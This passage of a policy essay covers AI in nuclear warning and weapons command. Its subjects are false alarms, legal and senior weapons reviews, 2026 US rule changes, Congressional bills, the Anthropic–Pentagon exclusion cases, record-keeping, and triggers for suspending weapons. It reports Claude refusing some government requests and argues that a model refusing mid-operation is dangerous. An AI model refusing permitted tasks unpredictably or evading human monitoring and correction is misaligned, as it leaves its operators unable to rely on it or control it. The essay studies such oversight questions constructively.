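Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise about AI, and Perimeter makes its position hard to interpret because the system is meant for when the president can no longer decide. China did not join the 2022 promise by the three Western powers, so its clearest commitment is the statement with Biden. China also says it would never use nuclear weapons first, which in principle gives it more time to decide. But the Pentagon believes China is building the ability to launch on warning, which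 would bring the same short deadlines.

### When a human decides but the machine has shaped the choice

Suppose a fault causes software to report a missile attack with 97% confidence. The officers at the warning centre have seen the software perform well for years, so they pass the report on. Another program drafts three possible responses, all nuclear strikes, because the planners told it to find military options. The briefing ends with six minutes left on a countdown, and the president picks the smallest strike.

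Every promise about the final decision was kept, but the president never learned that the radars had reported nothing, never saw the option of waiting and had no time to ask. Human control over the launch order is necessary, but reviewers who check only who gives the order will miss these problems. The wording about "informing" decisions is better, though a state could meet it by having an officer read the software's summary aloud.

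A reviewer can test whether the president has a real choice by running an exercise that covers the whole chain from warning to decision. Participants should include the people who would take part in a real alarm, including the president if possible. Some runs should simulate a false alarm in which one sensor contradicts the rest. The reviewer can then see whether anyone noticed, whether the doubt reached the president, and how many minutes were left by then. If changing only the order of the options on the screen changes what participants choose, the display is partly determining the decision.

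Such exercises could feed a simulated attack into the live warning system, as happened in 1979. They therefore need separate computers, with no connection that could carry their data into it.

The reviewer should also find out whether the checks are independent. If the same AI model filters the satellite data, interprets the radar data and writes the summary, a single fault could make all three falsely indicate an attack. The safety limits on accidental detonation would not help, because the weapon would be working as ordered. Information from at least one source should reach the officers without passing through the software that produced the warning. The president's list of options should always include waiting, with an explanation of what the country would lose by waiting and what it would still have.

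### AI that gives people more time

AI could also have helped in each of the historical alarms. Software that checked whether the warning computer agreed with the sensors would have exposed the exercise data in 1979. A program could recognise that numbers that jump at random come from a fault. A system trained on many pictures of sunlit clouds might not have reported five missiles to Petrov. If faster processing by AI also cut the assessment and briefing from 10 minutes to 7, the president in the first example would have 13 minutes to decide instead of 10.

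Even with a good filter, most alarms would be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack in any year is one in 10,000, and a warning system would always detect it but also produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. About one alarm in 1,000 would then be real. If AI removed nine out of ten false alarms and still missed no attacks, about one in 100 would be real. These numbers are invented, and the chance of a real attack would be much higher during a crisis. But they show that even a much better system would not justify launching on its alarm alone.

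The improvement could even be dangerous if people misread it. With the filter, the staff would see a false alarm about once a century, so nobody on duty would have handled one before. They might conclude that an alarm from such a good system must be real. As the system improved, staff would need to practise with false alarms more often, because they would get less experience of them on duty.

A filter can also suppress a real warning. This error usually does less harm than a false alarm that leads to a launch, if enough submarines survive to retaliate. A state whose few missiles are all in known locations would lose much more from a suppressed warning, and might refuse to let software hold one back. A safer filter would mark an alarm as doubtful and give the reason, such as "no radar has confirmed this", while still showing officers the original data.

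Leaders also have to use the minutes saved by faster warning to make the decision. Commanders in the war against Iran appear to have used saved time to act sooner instead. A nuclear command could likewise shorten its procedures, or rely more on a quick launch because it now seems safer. It should instead reserve the time for a fixed task, such as having an officer outside the warning centre examine the raw sensor data.

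Three extra minutes is also much less time than a change of policy could provide. If a government relied on submarines to retaliate, instead of planning to launch its land-based missiles before an attack arrived, its leader could wait for hours and would know whether anything had exploded. Supporters of quick launch reply that waiting might tempt an enemy to destroy the land-based missiles, and that an attack could cut communications with the submarines. AI could help with the second problem by keeping damaged communications working. That may be its most valuable use in nuclear command, because a president who trusts that an order will still get through later has less reason to launch immediately.

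## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a system

Exercises and independent sensors can keep people in charge of nuclear launch only if officials require them. The safeguards on other AI-supervised weapons also depend on officials, who decide whether to approve a weapon, monitor how it performs and withdraw it if it performs badly.

### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewing lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, and whether it causes worse injuries than its military purpose requires. They also ask whether users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, lasting and severe damage to the environment. A rifle passes easily, even though a soldier can murder someone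 with it, because the lawyers assess the weapon itself and not every later shot.

An AI-supervised weapon is harder to separate from its use, because some targeting decisions are built into its software. To judge whether users can aim the patrol drone at fighters, a lawyer needs to know where it will search, what its target profile describes and how many false positives it produces in such places. The lawyer may conclude that the drone is lawful against radar vehicles in open country but not against people in a town. The lawyer should write such conditions into the approval, and engineers should build as many as possible into the software's limits.

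The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding. The early review matters because adding an abort link to a design costs much less than adding one to 1,000 finished drones.

### Three signatures, twice

The patrol drone would also need a senior review under the directive. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. They check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the flexible American standard. They also check that the way the drone selects targets accounts for risks to everything else nearby, and that there is a plan for realistic tests.

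Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary as one of the three officials, who now need evidence instead of plans. The evidence must show that the training, controls and procedures let crews use the drone with the required judgement. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

An approval covers a particular use, so a modified drone needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. This rule is sensible, but a series of small updates can avoid review. If each weekly update raised the rate of false positives by 2%, no single update would look substantial, yet after a year the rate would be 2.8 times as high. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the approved one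 rather than with the previous week's.

### Weapons that skip the review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them from sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and that select only objects as targets
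- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Exempt weapons still need legal reviews and realistic tests, and officials must document why the exemption applies.

The air base's gun would probably qualify for the second exemption. The Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, seems to qualify too, because an aircraft counts as an object even with a crew inside. The exemption also depends on what "operator-supervised" means. Under the directive, operators must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A crew with seven seconds to decide may not manage that, so officials should time a real crew before they grant the exemption.

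The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover decision-support software such as Maven. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

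The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the department must now notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a waiver, in an unclassified notice that describes the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. They recommend also requiring a notice when a waiver runs longer than expected, since a temporary exception could otherwise last for years without further review in Congress.

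### How Britain does it

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Military lawyers review a new weapon at several points while the Ministry of Defence is buying it. Britain has no close equivalent of the American senior review, with its named officials and list of exemptions. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and leaves the details to be decided case by case. Rules from 2024 require each part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI.

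The British rules cover military AI in general, so they include software that produces target lists, which the American directive probably misses. The American directive is more useful to outsiders because anyone can read which officials must sign and what they must verify. Neither country routinely publishes its reviews of individual weapons, so the public in both has to trust that government lawyers are willing to reject weapons the government wants.

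### American rules in motion

Several American rules changed or came up for revision in 2026. In April, the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a targeting doctrine under which AI may come to initiate actions "with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

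The Pentagon official who promised a human in the loop for critical operational decisions also said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This statement about present practice doesn't contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical.

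Another official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and its senior review is meant for weapons that can attack without an operator's approval.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public. The new version has to fit the memorandum's aims of removing unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI and making military AI reliable and controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. These aims may conflict. The memorandum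 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules may stay secret.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the human role in decisions to use force into law. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the department would change its policy without thinking through the consequences. Horowitz is right that officers don't want weapons that fail, but this protects troops better than it protects civilians, because a drone that destroys its targets and also hits many bystanders may seem reliable to the unit that uses it.

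The September memo on counter-drone systems has the most immediate effect. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told lawyers to generally complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to the department's release (*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer). If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. The memo does not change the existing rules on using the systems. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

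Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that another service has already reviewed for the same use, but it is very little time for a gun with newly trained recognition software. The lawyers have some protection because the ten days start only when they have the information they need. They should treat test results from similar surroundings as part of that information.

The memo also makes refusal harder. According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. Requiring reasons is good practice, but people correct a machine less often when doing so takes extra work, and officials may refuse fewer doubtful systems for the same reason. Requiring an equally detailed explanation for approvals would remove this bias.

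Hegseth also wants a single command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the latest steps towards it. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a joint task force would meanwhile handle operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs could get lessons from the field to the testers quickly. But a unit whose job is to deploy weapons has a reason to pass them in testing, so an outside office should still check its tests.

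### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its bill, as Liang describes it, would require that a person be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and to intervene or end its attack. The weapon would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to give its controllers adequate information. These requirements would be in addition to the targeting records and the incident repository.

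The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill is stricter than the directive in some ways. Approvals would expire after three years, and the independent test office would have to ensure that every covered system works in realistic conditions, whichever purchasing route it took. Many fast-track programmes that can now avoid the office would no longer be able to.

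Their bill is looser than the directive in other ways. It would have one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, verify a weapon, while the directive requires three officials to approve it. The under secretary would, however, consult the vice chairman before fielding. The bill would also exempt supervised defensive weapons that fire at objects from both its testing rules and its review, whereas the directive exempts them only from review.

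The bill also has an exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defence secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives, and notify Congress. Any of the defence committees could then block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The secretary's test is close to the right one for delegation, because it compares the weapon with a supervised system instead of an unaided soldier. It would work only if the committees saw the evidence and had staff who could judge it.

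The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. This is useful because it is hard to hold anyone to account after a mistake without a record of who was in charge. The Senate text does not address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it.

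None of this is law yet. A Senate vote to open debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

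While officials and legislators argued over these rules, one supplier tried to set its own limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The Pentagon argued that commanders could not depend on a model that might refuse a lawful task. Claude had already refused some requests from government users, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed a particular overseas operation.

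On 3 March Hegseth excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that two courts have since reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against the government under the first law. She held that the law requires a bad motive, such as an intention to sabotage, and that Anthropic had none.

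On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute the company's good faith, but held that this law requires only a reasonable concern that the product might fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". He also rejected the company's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

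Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court does not appear to have answered yet. The rulings so far concern purchasing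 law. Neither court has decided whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon, or whether such a weapon would be lawful.

### Is a supplier a proper check?

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the September ruling because it meant that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". He has a point, because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and can't remove them. A company does not see the intelligence behind an attack, and troops who rely on its software could die if the software refuses to work when they need it. A company can also change its policy for commercial reasons, so a limit that depends on its goodwill may not last.

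A company that declines to sell its product for a certain use is not commanding anyone. A lorry maker can refuse to certify its lorry as an ambulance, and the army can then buy another vehicle. A developer also knows of weaknesses in its model that a buyer may take months to discover. If the developer warns that the model is not reliable enough to choose targets, an official who ignores the warning takes on much more of the responsibility for what follows.

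The supplier can enforce its limit more safely through the contract than through the software, because both sides understand a contractual restriction before the sale and the army can plan around it. A model that unexpectedly refuses in the middle of an operation is dangerous even if the refusal is justified, and testers should count such refusals as failures. A remote off switch controlled by the company would be worse still, because it would give private managers a veto over an operation already under way.

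The June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. This also helps safety, since an unannounced update could invalidate the test results. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault must rely on the government to act. Contracts should require the supplier to report the fault and name an official who must respond within a fixed time.

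A supplier's refusal also restricts only some uses. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the use of Maven, which Claude partly powered, in the war against Iran, because people formally approved the targets. Another company may accept work that one refuses. Suppliers can give useful warnings and decline work they think unsafe, but limits on a state's use of force have to come from laws and officials that bind every supplier.

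### What to record

Once a weapon is in service, its owner needs to be able to reconstruct each attack. The record should include the software version, the sensor data, the system's proposal and its score, the limits in force and the age of the map. It should also show what was on the operator's screen, what the operator did and when. The owner should also keep records of rejected proposals, because without them nobody can tell whether reviewers still catch errors.

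An attack drone destroys its own memory when it explodes. It can send data back while its link works, but jamming will often interrupt this. The launch unit should therefore keep a copy of the software and settings, so that investigators at least know what the drone was programmed to do. The directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but an army still has to decide how long to keep the data and who may see it.

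Near misses give earlier warning than accidents. Suppose a gun makes one wrong attack in every 1,000 engagements, and its crew stops another ten just in time. Over 200 engagements, the unit has about an 18% chance of seeing a wrong attack but an 87% chance of seeing at least one near miss. Crews will report near misses only if they don't expect to be punished for doing so, and will keep reporting them only if they see someone act on the reports.

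The reports should go to one place, because ten units that each see one odd event may all dismiss it. The Senate's repository would collect these reports. According to MeriTalk, the House bill includes a programme to track and fix AI problems across the department.

### Updates and investigations

An update can spread a new fault to every weapon at once. Testers should first run the new version on recorded cases, including every past near miss, and on new cases that the engineers have not seen. An army with 1,000 drones could then install it on 20, use those only under human approval for a week, and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

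Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 cover software changes written by AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must review and approve any AI-made change to safety-critical functions. However, a person reading a long list of these changes can miss errors, just as an analyst can with a long target list. The rules also require teams to record which models and important datasets they used to generate or test software, which would help investigators trace a fault to its origin.

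After an attack that may have hit the wrong target, investigators should first secure the records, before a software update overwrites them. They can then run the same sensor data through the same software version. If the software repeats the error, such as marking a farmer's lorry as a launcher, the fault will probably recur, and every unit with that version needs to know. If it doesn't, the cause may be a wrong database entry, a damaged sensor or an order that set the limits too wide. Somebody independent of both the manufacturer and the unit that approved the attack should lead the investigation, because both have a reason to shift the blame.

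Users can't wait for the full report, as the Minab case showed. They need a short warning that describes what is known so far about the failure and what to avoid until the cause is found.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

The directive requires monitoring, but it sets no threshold at which officials must suspend a weapon. If commanders wait until after an accident to choose one, they will be deciding in the middle of a war, when they badly want to keep the weapon. They should write the thresholds into the original approval.

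Some events should stop a weapon the first time they happen. Others could be bad luck, so the weapon should be suspended only after a set number of them. Suppose officials approved a gun that makes one wrong attack per 1,000 engagements, and the army uses it 500 times a month. It should then make a wrong attack about once every two months. If three wrong attacks in one month trigger a suspension, a gun that still meets the standard will be suspended by chance in about one month in 70. If the true rate rises sixfold, there is a 58% chance that the gun will be suspended in the first month. Lowering the trigger to two raises that chance to 80%, but a gun that still meets the standard would be suspended in about one month in 11. The lower trigger is better where a wrong attack is likely to kill civilians and the base has another defence.

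This works only if the army finds out about its wrong attacks, and it often won't. The approval therefore needs triggers that do not depend on knowing who was hit.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The weapon attacks something on the list of intolerable mistakes, such as an airliner | Stop every weapon that runs the same software |
| It fires outside its permitted area, or a stop command fails | Stop every weapon of that type |
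| Wrong attacks reach the agreed number in a month | Stop automatic fire until investigators find the cause |
| Reviewers catch too few planted errors | Stop using the target list for attacks |
| Records are missing, or the software version is not the approved one | Stop that weapon until someone explains why |
| The enemy's vehicles or the surroundings no longer resemble the tests | Stop attacks in those conditions until new tests |

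Anyone in the crew should be able to suspend the weapon at once, without asking a superior. Someone outside the unit should decide whether to switch it back on, after seeing what caused the problem and what has changed. Making the weapon easier to suspend than to restart is justified for most weapons that attack, because a target that escapes can often be attacked later.

Suspending a system is harder to justify for air defence, because it can leave people undefended, as the 2003 restrictions on the Patriot could have done. A base should therefore plan in advance how it will manage without its gun, for example by moving aircraft under cover or borrowing another unit's battery. A partial suspension may be enough. If the gun has mistaken light aircraft for drones, the base could require human approval for slow targets and keep automatic fire against missiles.

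An approval should also expire if nobody renews it. The three-year term in the Coons and Reed bill may suit a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but it is too long for a drone that hunts vehicles in a war where both sides change their equipment every few weeks. When officials withdraw a weapon for good, they need to remove its software from stored units and warn any allies who bought it, or the same fault may appear later in another army's weapons.
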